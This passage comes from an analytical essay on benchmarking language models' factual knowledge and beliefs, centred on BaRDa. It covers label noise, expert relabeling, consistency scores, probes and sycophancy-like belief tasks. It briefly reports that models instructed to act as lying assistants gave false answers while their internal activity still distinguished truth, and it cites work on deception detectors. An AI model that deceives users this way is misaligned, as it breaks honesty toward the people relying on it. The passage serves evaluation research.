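Clark and colleagues call BaRDa's labels "necessarily noisy" but do not estimate how many are wrong, so the table only shows what each possible error rate would imply. GPT-4's score could come from a model that misjudges one statement in eight or from one that never errs. Each extra point of assumed label error raises the estimate of GPT-4's true accuracy by about one point, so not knowing the label error rate matters more than the 0.7-point margin from the choice of statements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess medical tests without a perfect reference, describes algebraic corrections of this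 kind, all of which require the reference's error rates.

Random label errors leave the order of the models unchanged but multiply the gaps between their scores by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If a random 10% of BaRDa's labels were wrong, the true gap between curie and GPT-4 would be about 16 points instead of the measured 13.

Wrong labels also make a test less precise. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived how many imperfectly labelled items it takes to replace one perfectly labelled item. By a rough calculation from the standard error, if 10% of BaRDa's labels were wrong, it would take about five of its statements to match the precision of one correctly labelled statement in measuring GPT-4's accuracy. The whole test would be as precise as about 1,800 correctly labelled statements.

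An expert could estimate e by rechecking a random sample of labels. If 25 of 500 were wrong, the estimate would be 5%, give or take 1.9 points. Assuming the errors are random, GPT-4's true accuracy would then be between about 90% and 93%. Scoring GPT-4 on only the 500 rechecked statements would avoid that assumption, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

Errors may also be more common under one label than the other. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) allows for this by letting error rates depend on the correct label. In BaRDa, about 1,000 of the 2,319 "false" labels rest on the assumption that a wrong exam answer makes a false statement. Suppose 300 of those statements are true and every other label is right. Then 3.3% of all labels and 13% of the "false" labels would be wrong. A perfect model would score 96.7% on plain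 accuracy and 93.5% on balanced accuracy.

### When a model shares the raters' mistakes

The formula fails if the model and the raters tend to be wrong about the same statements, such as "copper is magnetic", perhaps because both learned from the same web pages.

Let s be the share of the wrong labels that the model agrees with. It has gained e × s in undeserved credit and lost e × (1 − s) in deserved credit, so

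a = A + e(1 − 2s)

Wherever the errors fall, wrong labels raise a model's score if it agrees with more than half of them and lower it if it agrees with fewer. If 5% of BaRDa's labels were wrong, GPT-4, which scored 87.1%, could have a true accuracy anywhere from 82.1%, if it agreed with all the wrong labels, to 92.1%, if it agreed with none. The limit of 12.9% in the table above also no longer applies, because a model that shares the raters' errors can score 87.1% even when more than 12.9% of the labels are wrong.

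These errors can reverse the ranking of two models. In the example below, 50 of the 1,000 statements have wrong labels. Model C repeats the raters' misconceptions, while Model D mostly answers those 50 statements correctly.

| | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches on the 950 correct labels | 855 | 874 |
| Matches on the 50 wrong labels | 45 | 5 |
| Observed accuracy | 90.0% | 87.9% |
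| True accuracy | 86.0% | 91.9% |

Model C leads by two points on the test, although its true accuracy is six points lower. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two new tests against an imperfect older one. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between the new tests was strongly biased only when just one of them shared the older test's errors.

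Wrong labels are most likely to change the ranking of models whose scores are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which is about programs that work out which meaning of a word a sentence uses, notes that when the leading systems are within a point of one another, the few percent of labels that are wrong start to decide their order. On BaRDa, GPT-3.5 leads davinci by 2.0 points. If 5% of the labels were wrong, correcting them would erase that lead if GPT-3.5 had agreed with 20 percentage points more of the wrong labels than davinci had. Even with 10% wrong labels, erasing GPT-4's lead over curie would take a gap of 65 percentage points. GPT-4, the stronger model, would also have to share more of the raters' mistakes than curie, which is unlikely.

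### What happened when experts corrected four datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) measured these effects on real data in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* The task was to decide whether a text is consistent with a source document. They took 160 examples from each of four existing datasets and averaged the answers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 over four prompts. Wherever this combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example independently, without seeing the label or the models' answer, and then discussed their disagreements.

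| Dataset | Text to check | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNBM | news summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | claims based on Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. In one case, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the text "She is the nominee in 2016" was wrongly labeled "inconsistent". Across the four datasets, when the models disagreed with a label, the experts agreed with the models a little under half the time. But when the models were over 95% sure of the opposite answer, more than two-thirds of the labels were wrong.

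Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The largest relative gain was 15%, on a measure of how reliably a model scores consistent texts higher than inconsistent ones. On that measure, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth; it is a smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples from the same datasets.

The four samples are the same size, so the overall error rate is about 13%. With that rate and an observed accuracy of 73%, the formula for random errors predicts a true accuracy of 81% for GPT-4, close to the 83% that the researchers found. For DeBERTa-v3 it predicts a rise from 76% to 85%, but accuracy fell to 73%. The more general formula implies that DeBERTa-v3 agreed with about 61% of the wrong labels and GPT-4 with about 12%. DeBERTa-v3 probably agreed with more of them because it had learned from the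 original labels and picked up their errors, as Nahum and colleagues suggest.

The researchers also paid ordinary crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk to judge 400 examples, with three workers per example, and explain their answers. They rejected nearly half of the submissions, many of which had meaningless or copied explanations. Among the accepted answers, agreement was barely above chance, and the majority votes matched the corrected labels little better than random guessing. All three workers agreed on 41% of the examples. Of the examples they unanimously called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

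The experts agreed with each other on 76% of the examples they judged, and on 93% after discussion. GPT-4 gave matching answers across its four prompts 85% of the time, but matching answers can still be wrong. The 1,200 crowd answers cost $572, while running GPT-4 on all 640 examples cost about $4.50 per prompt.

None of these rates carries over directly to BaRDa. Annotators judged whether a text was consistent with its source, which can differ from whether it is true. Comparing a summary with a news article also takes sustained attention, and one small discrepancy makes the whole text inconsistent. A crowdworker who misses such a detail could still judge "metal conducts electricity" correctly. However, training annotators and combining their votes doesn't guarantee a low error rate. In MNBM, 17% of the original labels were wrong, and in BEGIN 21% were, even though each label came from a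 majority vote of three trained annotators.

### Real mistakes among the label errors

As a model improves, wrong labels cause a larger share of its misses. On a test with 5% random label errors, they cause 17% of the misses of a model that is truly right 80% of the time, but 84% of the misses of one that is right 99% of the time. The other 16% of the better model's misses are its own errors, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all as faults in the test.

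Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen older tests of mathematics, logic, reading and other skills. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the listed one. They corrected wrong listed answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They called the revised tests "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

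On eight of the fourteen tests where scores could be compared, faults in the test explained at least three-quarters of the models' apparent errors. On SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. In one faulty problem, the text gave the number of bags as 14 and the question was how many bags there were, but the listed answer was 2. On a test of what pronouns refer to, however, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all of those errors were genuine.

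Most of the models still failed some easy questions. In one, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model has to identify what got full of ink. Many models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there cannot be a fraction of a bus. When the researchers wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

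Some of GPT-4's misses on BaRDa also appear to come from disputable labels, but others are plain errors that would remain if those labels were corrected, such as its "no" to "Humans have hearts".

### The regrading of physics tests

Errors in a benchmark can lower a strong model's score. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review six physics benchmarks on which leading models had scored poorly. Of 308 cases that the reviewers classified as errors, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, 95 from graders that rejected correct answers, and 19 from the model's own mistakes.

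Grading errors were common when a program compared formulas. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was the equivalent √6P/18. BaRDa's yes/no answers largely avoid this problem. Faults in the questions are more relevant to BaRDa. A physics problem with a missing assumption can have no single right answer, and "A desk is usually short in length" has the same problem because it leaves out what the desk is being compared with.

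A large rise in score after corrections can depend on which questions reviewers checked. On the physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after reviewers removed 86 questions that they judged faulty. They had examined only the 98 questions that this model failed repeatedly in a separate run. The model answered about 96 of 202 questions correctly per attempt before the removal and about 91 of 116 afterwards, so the score rose because the total shrank. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but nobody applied the same scrutiny to the 104 questions that the model had passed, and any of those with a wrong reference answer still counted in its favour.

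The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and similar materials, is more convincing. The reviewers examined every question, regardless of how the model had answered. They found faults in 30, fixed 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method.

Expert review was also imperfect. On the four benchmarks where Ansari and colleagues reviewed only failures, two reviewers disagreed about the source of the error in 56 of the 196 questions they both reviewed, or 29%. A third reviewer settled these cases. Reviewers should agree more often on elementary science statements, except the vague ones.

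### Reviewing the conflicts between model and label

The most direct remedy for BaRDa would be to have experts review each statement where a model's answer differs from the label. GPT-4's answers differed from 1,161 labels, so at two minutes per statement one expert would need about 39 hours, far less than rechecking all 9,000 statements would take.

Reviewing only the labels a model disagrees with also inflates its score. Each correction turns a mismatch into a match, while wrong labels that the model agrees with remain and still count as correct answers. In the earlier example, reviewing each model's own conflicts would raise Model C from 90.0% to 90.5%, although its true accuracy is 86.0%. Model D would go from 87.9% to 92.4%, only half a point above its true accuracy. The procedure inflates scores most for models that share the raters' misconceptions. The corrected labels from Nahum and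 colleagues were also affected, because the researchers kept the original label whenever their combined models agreed with it.

Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, advises against using it to calculate a test's accuracy, because both the new test and the older one may be wrong even when they agree. It says an unbiased estimate requires a trustworthy reference and a recheck of at least some cases where the two tests agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a way to calculate accuracy after rechecking all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

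The review findings in this example are invented. Suppose experts reviewed the 1,161 BaRDa statements on which GPT-4 disagreed with the label and found 400 wrong labels. Correcting those alone would raise GPT-4's score to 91.5%. Suppose they also checked 300 of the 7,839 statements on which GPT-4 matched the label and found 6 wrong labels, or 2%. That rate would suggest that GPT-4 matched a wrong label about 157 times, and that its true accuracy is 89.8%. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 91%, so a careful study would check more statements.

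Vendrow and colleagues reduced the bias by inspecting every question that at least one of several models answered differently from the label. A wrong label then goes uninspected only if every model's answer matches it. They acknowledge that this happens, and it is more likely when the label reflects a popular misconception that many models have learned from similar text.

### Dropping or separating the doubtful statements

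Scoring models only on statements with a unanimous vote requires no new labelling, because the votes already exist. But it keeps wrong labels that come from misconceptions all the raters share, and BaRDa's unanimous subset has no false statements. The remaining statements are also easier. The FDA warns of the same effect in medicine, where a study that leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose overstates a test's accuracy. A higher score on the unanimous subset can therefore come from cleaner labels, easier statements or both.

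A "neither" label describes vague statements more accurately than a forced choice between true and false. If 4% of statements had no right answer and their labels were effectively arbitrary, a perfect model would lose about two percentage points of accuracy. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), a project called HLE-Verified took this approach with *Humanity's Last Exam*, sorting its questions into verified, revised and uncertain. But the extra label creates a new source of disagreement, as in CommonClaim, because raters must decide how vague a statement has to be to count as "neither".

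Researchers can keep the uncertain statements and show how much they could affect the score. For medical tests that sometimes give an unclear result, the FDA suggests reporting accuracy twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. BaRDa's users could similarly report one score on the clear statements, and then the highest and lowest scores that the uncertain ones would allow. If 5% of the statements were uncertain, those two limits would be five percentage points apart. That range is wide, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty in the labels.

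### Letting models find the suspect labels

Models can search a whole dataset for suspect labels with very little effort, but the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong varies greatly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half of the models gave the same answer and it differed from the label. Of about 1,000 flagged labels that received a verdict, 24% were wrong, 65% were right, and most of the rest were uncertain. Replacing these labels with the models' majority answer would have introduced more errors than it fixed.

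A better sign of a wrong label is that strong models' answers mostly contradict it while weak models' answers mostly match it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability to find suspect items. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, flagged questions on which models that were better overall did worse. The share of questions flagged depended on the models used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 4% with one family of models and 28% with a mixture of families. They treat the flags as a guide for reviewers, since a question can show this pattern without being faulty.

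Models used to confirm label errors can disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) asked three models to review 450 suspect pairs of chatbot replies, where the label records which reply people preferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 labels wrong, but at least two models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. Models can also miss errors that a person would catch. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image datasets, two model judges found about two-thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in most of one dataset, and almost none of those the annotator found in another.

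Wrong labels that models miss when checking a dataset are a particular problem in a test of models, because the tested models may make the same mistakes. If "copper is magnetic" is labeled true, and both GPT-4 and the checking models rate it true, the error stays in the test and GPT-4's answer is still scored as correct. The FDA objects to a similar circularity in medicine, when researchers judge a new test against a procedure that includes the new test's own result. For BaRDa, models from several companies could flag labels for experts to check first, but the experts would also need to check a random sample of the labels that no model flagged.

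## Does a correct answer show that the model knows the fact?

Even when the gold label is right, a matching answer can come from a lucky guess or a habit of saying "yes". Philosophers usually hold that knowledge requires more than being right. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes it as a true belief that is especially well supported. Comparing one answer with a gold label tests only whether the answer is true.

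A researcher can check for more by asking further questions. A model that knows that metal conducts electricity should also:

- answer "yes" to a paraphrase, such as "Can an electric current pass through metal?"
- answer "no" to the negation, "metal does not conduct electricity"
- accept what follows, for example that a copper wire conducts electricity, if it also accepts that copper is a metal
- keep its answer under pressure, such as a user who disagrees or a prompt that cites a source for the opposite.

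Knowing a fact is a matter of degree. A person can know that whales are mammals without having concluded that whales produce milk. But a model that directly contradicts itself about a simple fact can hardly be said to know it. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a real exchange in which a model agreed that oxygen is colourless and then gave its colour as blue. It also named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, then said that the gas plants produce is green. A true/false test with only the first question would have marked the model correct.

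Negation is the easiest check to run on a large scale. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked openly available models to judge simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country, as well as their negations and pairs of statements joined by "either ... or".

| Model | Plain statements | Negated statements | "Either ... or" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B (second version) | 95.2% | 86.2% | 61.3% |
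| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 93.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.0% | 97.2% | 90.2% |

If each plain statement has one negation, Mistral judged both versions correctly for between 81% and 86% of the facts, well below its 95% on plain statements. The difference is small for the two large models. The "either ... or" column tests a simple consequence, since anyone who accepts a statement should accept that either it or some other statement is true. Some of the low scores may come from the wording, because "either ... or" can also mean "one but not both".

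Fu and colleagues mainly studied what happens when developers compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely. With 2 bits per parameter instead of 16, Mistral still classified 77% of the plain statements correctly, but only 53% of the negated ones, which is close to guessing.

### Belief as acting as if a statement were true

Clark and colleagues take their notion of belief from philosophy, where one view is that an agent believes a statement p if it "acts as if p was true". A researcher can test for belief in this sense by observing what the agent does.

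According to dispositionalism, believing a statement means being disposed to do things such as agree with it, show surprise if it turns out to be false, accept what it implies and rely on it when making plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates this view with an imaginary alien named Rudolfo, who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like a person. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what goes on inside his head.

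BaRDa's factual accuracy score tests only whether a model agrees with a statement. Clark and colleagues consider it "somewhat meaningless" to say that a system believes a statement if the system does not confirm the statement's consequences. By that standard, a single "yes" is evidence of a belief but not enough to establish one.

The main objection to defining belief by behaviour is that behaviour also depends on what an agent wants. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), accounts for this by defining people as believing P when they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Inferring a model's belief from its answer therefore requires assuming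 something about its goal, such as that it is trying to answer truthfully.

A model's answer does not always reflect what it knows. When Fu and colleagues told models that they were dishonest assistants who always lie, the models often gave false answers, although their internal activity still distinguished true statements from false ones. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Murray Shanahan and others have argued that chatbot behaviour is best understood as role-play. A model playing a medieval astronomer might say that the sun goes around the Earth, but we would learn little from that about how it would answer a neutral question.

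A dispositionalist can reply that a belief shows in behaviour across many situations, so one lie does not prove that the belief is absent. This reply works only if the model's behaviour is stable enough to form a pattern. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it often isn't, because models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Stability also seems to vary with the subject. In a 2025 study described in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Slocum and colleagues found that further training could give models invented beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge, but beliefs that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle.

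Other philosophers think belief takes more than behaviour. Representationalists hold that a believer must have an internal state that stands for the fact and plays the right part in its thinking. Clark and colleagues cite an encyclopedia entry by Eric Schwitzgebel for their definition. He is a dispositionalist, but his own theory is stricter than theirs. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) includes in belief dispositions to think in certain ways and to have certain conscious experiences, so the right answers alone would not be enough.

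The objection about desires applies only weakly to BaRDa, because the prompt is neutral, gives the model no role to play and asks only for the truth. A "yes" is therefore reasonable evidence that the model treats the statement as true. The larger weakness is that the score uses only one answer per statement, which Clark and colleagues partly address with a third score that measures consistency.

### BaRDa's consistency score

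The consistency score uses only the reasoning steps whose premises and inference a model accepts. It is the share of these steps whose conclusion the model also accepts:

consistency = steps with premises, inference and conclusion accepted / steps with premises and inference accepted

The BaRDa paper describes an imaginary model that accepts that Phobos is a moon, that moons orbit planets, and that "Phobos orbits Mars" follows. The model then rejects "Phobos orbits Mars", which lowers its consistency score. Phobos does orbit Mars, but the paper's table labels the statement false, so the model's mistake would raise its factual accuracy. The labelling error doesn't affect the consistency score, which is calculated without gold labels.

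| Model | Premises and inference accepted | Conclusion also accepted | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 curie | 2,649 | 2,598 | 98.1% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 1,613 | 1,485 | 92.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,293 | 1,115 | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 1,344 | 1,251 | 93.1% |

Curie, the least accurate model, has the highest consistency. Clark and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to answer "true" to everything. Only 1,178 of the 3,000 steps combine true statements with a valid inference, but curie accepted 2,598 in full. At least 1,420 of those contain a false statement or an invalid inference. In steps where every statement was true, curie accepted 90% of the invalid inferences.

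A model that says "yes" to every question has a consistency of 100%, because it never rejects a conclusion. If it said "yes" to a random 95% of questions, its consistency would be about 95%, even though its answers would be unrelated. A consistency score shows that a model's beliefs fit together only if it is clearly higher than the rate at which the model accepts conclusions in general. Clark and colleagues don't report that rate.

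The other three scores are more informative, because those models accepted far fewer steps. GPT-3.5's 86.2% fits its low reasoning accuracy. The one-point difference between davinci and GPT-4 is within the margin of error, which is about 1.9 points even if the steps are treated as independent. Each model is also scored on a different set of steps, because its own answers determine which steps count.

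A low consistency score can reflect good judgment. Suppose a model accepts that mammals give birth to live young, that a platypus is a mammal, and that it would be reasonable to conclude that a platypus gives birth to live young. It should still reject the conclusion, because platypuses lay eggs. A model that knows the exceptions to generic statements will sometimes break the consistency rule in this way, and the score will penalize it.

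### BeliefBank and the repair of inconsistent answers

Two of BaRDa's three authors had worked on consistency before. For BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues collected 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, such as "a poodle is a dog", and 2,612 rules connecting them. Some rules are implications (if something is a dog, it has a tail), and others exclude a combination (if something is a dog, it is not a bird).

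People labelled the basic facts about each animal or plant by hand, and the other labels came from the rules. For example, once someone had marked "a poodle is a dog" true, the rules implied that "a poodle has a tail" is true and "a poodle is a bird" is false. Kassner and colleagues call these labels "silver" rather than gold because the rules have exceptions.

The model tested was Macaw, a question-answering system from the Allen Institute. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Its consistency was only 72.5%, far below curie's on BaRDa, although both models answered "yes" too readily. The difference comes from rules that exclude combinations, such as the rule that nothing is both a dog and a bird. These make up about 30% of the rules, so if all rules applied equally often,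 always answering "yes" would give a consistency of about 70%, only slightly below Macaw's.

Kassner and colleagues then did not change the model itself but revised its answers with a constraint solver, a program that looks for the set of answers with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for changing an answer rises with the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the rule's weight. Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that a poodle is a dog and 0.3 confident that it has no tail, and the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, which gives a penalty of 0.8. Changing the first answer gives a penalty of 0.9, and changing the second gives a penalty of only 0.3, so the solver changes the second answer to "a poodle has a tail".

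The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and accuracy from 69.3% to 85.8%. Accuracy here is measured by F1, which combines the share of true statements the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. Showing the model its own related answers before each new question brought the figures to 97.0% and 86.6%. For example, the model answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, but "no" after being shown that a swallow is not a fish. It evidently had a relevant fact available the first time but didn't use it.

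Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the test's design, because most of the rules that the solver enforced had also produced the silver labels. Answers that obey the rules will therefore tend to match the labels, and the improvement might be smaller on independent labels. The solver could also introduce errors. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed that answer based on the combined weight of clues such as rats having tails and catching mice.

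### When the statement is someone's belief

The test on which GPT-3.5 leaned so heavily towards "yes" is called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), and it also examines how models handle other people's beliefs. The researchers checked true statements from ten subjects against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and altered details to make the false ones. Each of the 1,000 statements appears in 13 kinds of question, for a total of 13,000 questions. The version published in November 2025 covers 24 models.

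The scoring is more generous for false statements than for true ones. Under the rules Suzgun and colleagues give, a model can answer either "no" or "undeterminable" to a false statement and be right, but only "yes" counts for a true one. A model that called everything undeterminable would score 100% on false statements and 0% on true ones. The averages of just over 91% that Nature Asia reports for newer models, on both true and false statements, are therefore not quite comparable. The scoring may also partly explain why OpenAI's o1 got 98.2% of the false statements right and 94.4% of the true ones, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*.

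Scores changed much more when the question was about a person's belief. In one task, the user says "I believe that [statement]" and then asks "Do I believe that [statement]?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not the statement is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek's R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user's mistake instead of confirming that the user held the belief.

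The newer models answered correctly 95% of the time when another person, James or Mary, held the false belief, compared with 62.6% when the user held it. Dolan reports that adding "really" to the question ("Do I *really* believe ...?") lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on users' false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%.

A model can have the fact and still score low on this task. A model that replies that people use more than 10% of their brains has the science right but answers the wrong question. James Zou, the study's senior author, says in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that models know many facts but lack a consistent picture of the person they are talking to. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, also treats attributing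 a belief and checking a fact as different tasks. Nguyen and Salim found that telling models not to check facts helps a great deal, which also suggests that the models misread the question.

A model may also answer questions about belief correctly without reasoning about belief. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on remarks like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," which can be true but sound absurd when asserted. The models mostly recognised the oddity, and accepted such sentences far more often when the speaker was only reading a line aloud. But their written reasoning suggested that they had recalled a rule about these sentences, known as Moore's paradox, rather than thought about what the speaker believed. Some models named Moore in over 89% of their reasoning. A model that correctly labels a statement about metal may likewise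 only be recalling a sentence about it, and its one-word answer would not show the difference.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

If a model's words can mislead, its internal activity might be a better guide. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tested this in 2023 with true and false statements on six topics. For five topics, including animals and chemical elements, they took facts from tables and made false versions by swapping in random values, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. For the sixth, general science, ChatGPT wrote the true and false statements, and two people checked them.

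They then trained a probe to classify statements as true or false from the numbers inside a model as it processes them. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not simply memorise the relevant facts. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results. With the middle layer of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probe was right 83% of the time on average and 81% on the science statements. Asking a model in words, with a few solved examples, gave about 51% on the same science statements. A probe of the same kind on BERT, an older language model, got only 54% on average, so the wording of the statements did not reveal the answers.

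These results suggest that a model can have learned more than its wrong answers show. Llama 2 seems to have contained information about truth that prompting did not bring out. This gap is probably much smaller for models that answer nearly all such questions correctly, like those in the table from Fu and colleagues.

Servedio and colleagues doubted that the original statements were hard enough, since random swaps produce absurd statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They made new false statements that the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, and kept only facts that the model seemed to have learned. Accuracy on the five table-based topics fell from 83% to 74% with a probe trained on the old statements, and to 77% with one trained on the new. For animals, it fell from 79% to 58% and 63% respectively, although there were only 116 animal statements.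 The science statements did not come from a table, so the researchers could not make harder versions of them.

The probe did worst on the model's own answers to quiz questions. Servedio and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. A probe trained and tested on these answers was right only 59% of the time. This is a hard test, because the model's answers were inconsistent on every question, and it may not have had a settled answer for the probe to detect. The result is still evidence against the idea that a model contains a reliable record of what is true that we could check when we doubt its answers.

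### Claims with a citation attached

Another test is whether a model keeps its answer when someone cites an authority. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built the AuthorityBench benchmark from about 110,000 claims, roughly a quarter of them from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Each science claim has the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]", with either the correct answer or a wrong option. The researchers presented the claims with a real citation, an invented one or none, and had another model judge whether each reply was factually wrong.

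All seven models did worst on true claims with an invented citation. Their error rates were higher than on true claims without a citation, by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised the error rate in six of the seven models. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference, so famous names alone do not explain the effect.

Those figures combine science with law, medicine and general knowledge. The most striking result, error rates of 35% to 77%, is for general knowledge alone. In science, citations appeared to reduce errors in some models, an effect that Khurana and colleagues attribute to a statistical artefact. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that a citation would change a model's answer to an ordinary school-science question.

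The test's results can also be hard to interpret, because a sentence that begins "According to" and names an invented article is partly false even if its scientific claim is true. A model may therefore reject the sentence because of the citation rather than the claim. A second question, asked after the model has seen the citation, could test the claim alone.

### Which tests an accuracy score can replace

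A very high accuracy score can make the consistency test unnecessary. If a model accepts the premises and the inference but rejects the conclusion, at least one of those answers must be wrong, provided that the gold labels are consistent. A model with few errors therefore has few inconsistencies. If it made 60 mistakes on BaRDa's statements and inferences combined, and no statement appeared twice, it could have at most 60 inconsistent steps. GPT-4 got 1,161 statements and about 624 inferences wrong, so the consistency score was needed to show that it had only 93 inconsistent steps.

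Accuracy can also measure how well a model handles negation, but only if the test includes each statement and its negation. A model that always answers "yes" would then score 50%, so the test would have exposed curie's tendency to answer "yes". BaRDa does not pair its statements this way.

Researchers need to compare a model's answers to paraphrases statement by statement, even when its average score hardly changes. A model could score 90% with each of two wordings but be right under both for only 80% of the statements, if it made its mistakes on different statements each time.

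An accuracy score on neutral questions cannot replace tests that put the model in other situations. The newer models in KaBLE judged over 91% of false statements correctly, but confirmed that a user held a false belief only 62.6% of the time. A developer who saw only the first figure would not have predicted the second. Accuracy on neutral questions also doesn't predict whether a model will lie when instructed to or invent citations. Probes measure what information a model contains rather than what it outputs. For someone building a science tutor, tests with a mistaken or insistent user are probably the most useful addition, because pupils will often be mistaken and insistent.

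## What can such scores say about the models of 2025 and 2026?

No model newer than GPT-4, which scored 87.1%, seems to have a published BaRDa result. The closest substitute is the fact-checking part of KaBLE, which Stanford University researchers ran on 24 models. The newer models averaged just over 91% on it, but the statements, prompt and scoring rules all differ from BaRDa's. ARC, the collection of school exam questions behind much of BaRDa, provides more evidence because developers still report scores on it.

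### School science near the ceiling

In April 2026 the Chinese company Tencent published results for its model Hy3 preview and three competitors on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. All four are base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The table also shows their scores on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Challenge | SimpleQA |
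| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 1,043 | 96.7% | 34.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 | 96.3% | 29.3% |
| Hy3 preview | 295 | 96.0% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 94.7% | 26.2% |

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so the best of these models missed about 39 and the worst about 63. In 2018, neural models scored barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scores have barely changed since April. LLM Reference's *ARC*, a page that collects published results, quotes a later Tencent table in which five models score between 95.0% and 97.3%.

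Models also do very well on physics harder than school science. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports average scores on classical mechanics of 98.7% for ChatGPT-5.1, 99.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 100% for DeepSeek-V3.2, all models released in late 2025. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 96.6% on electromagnetism.

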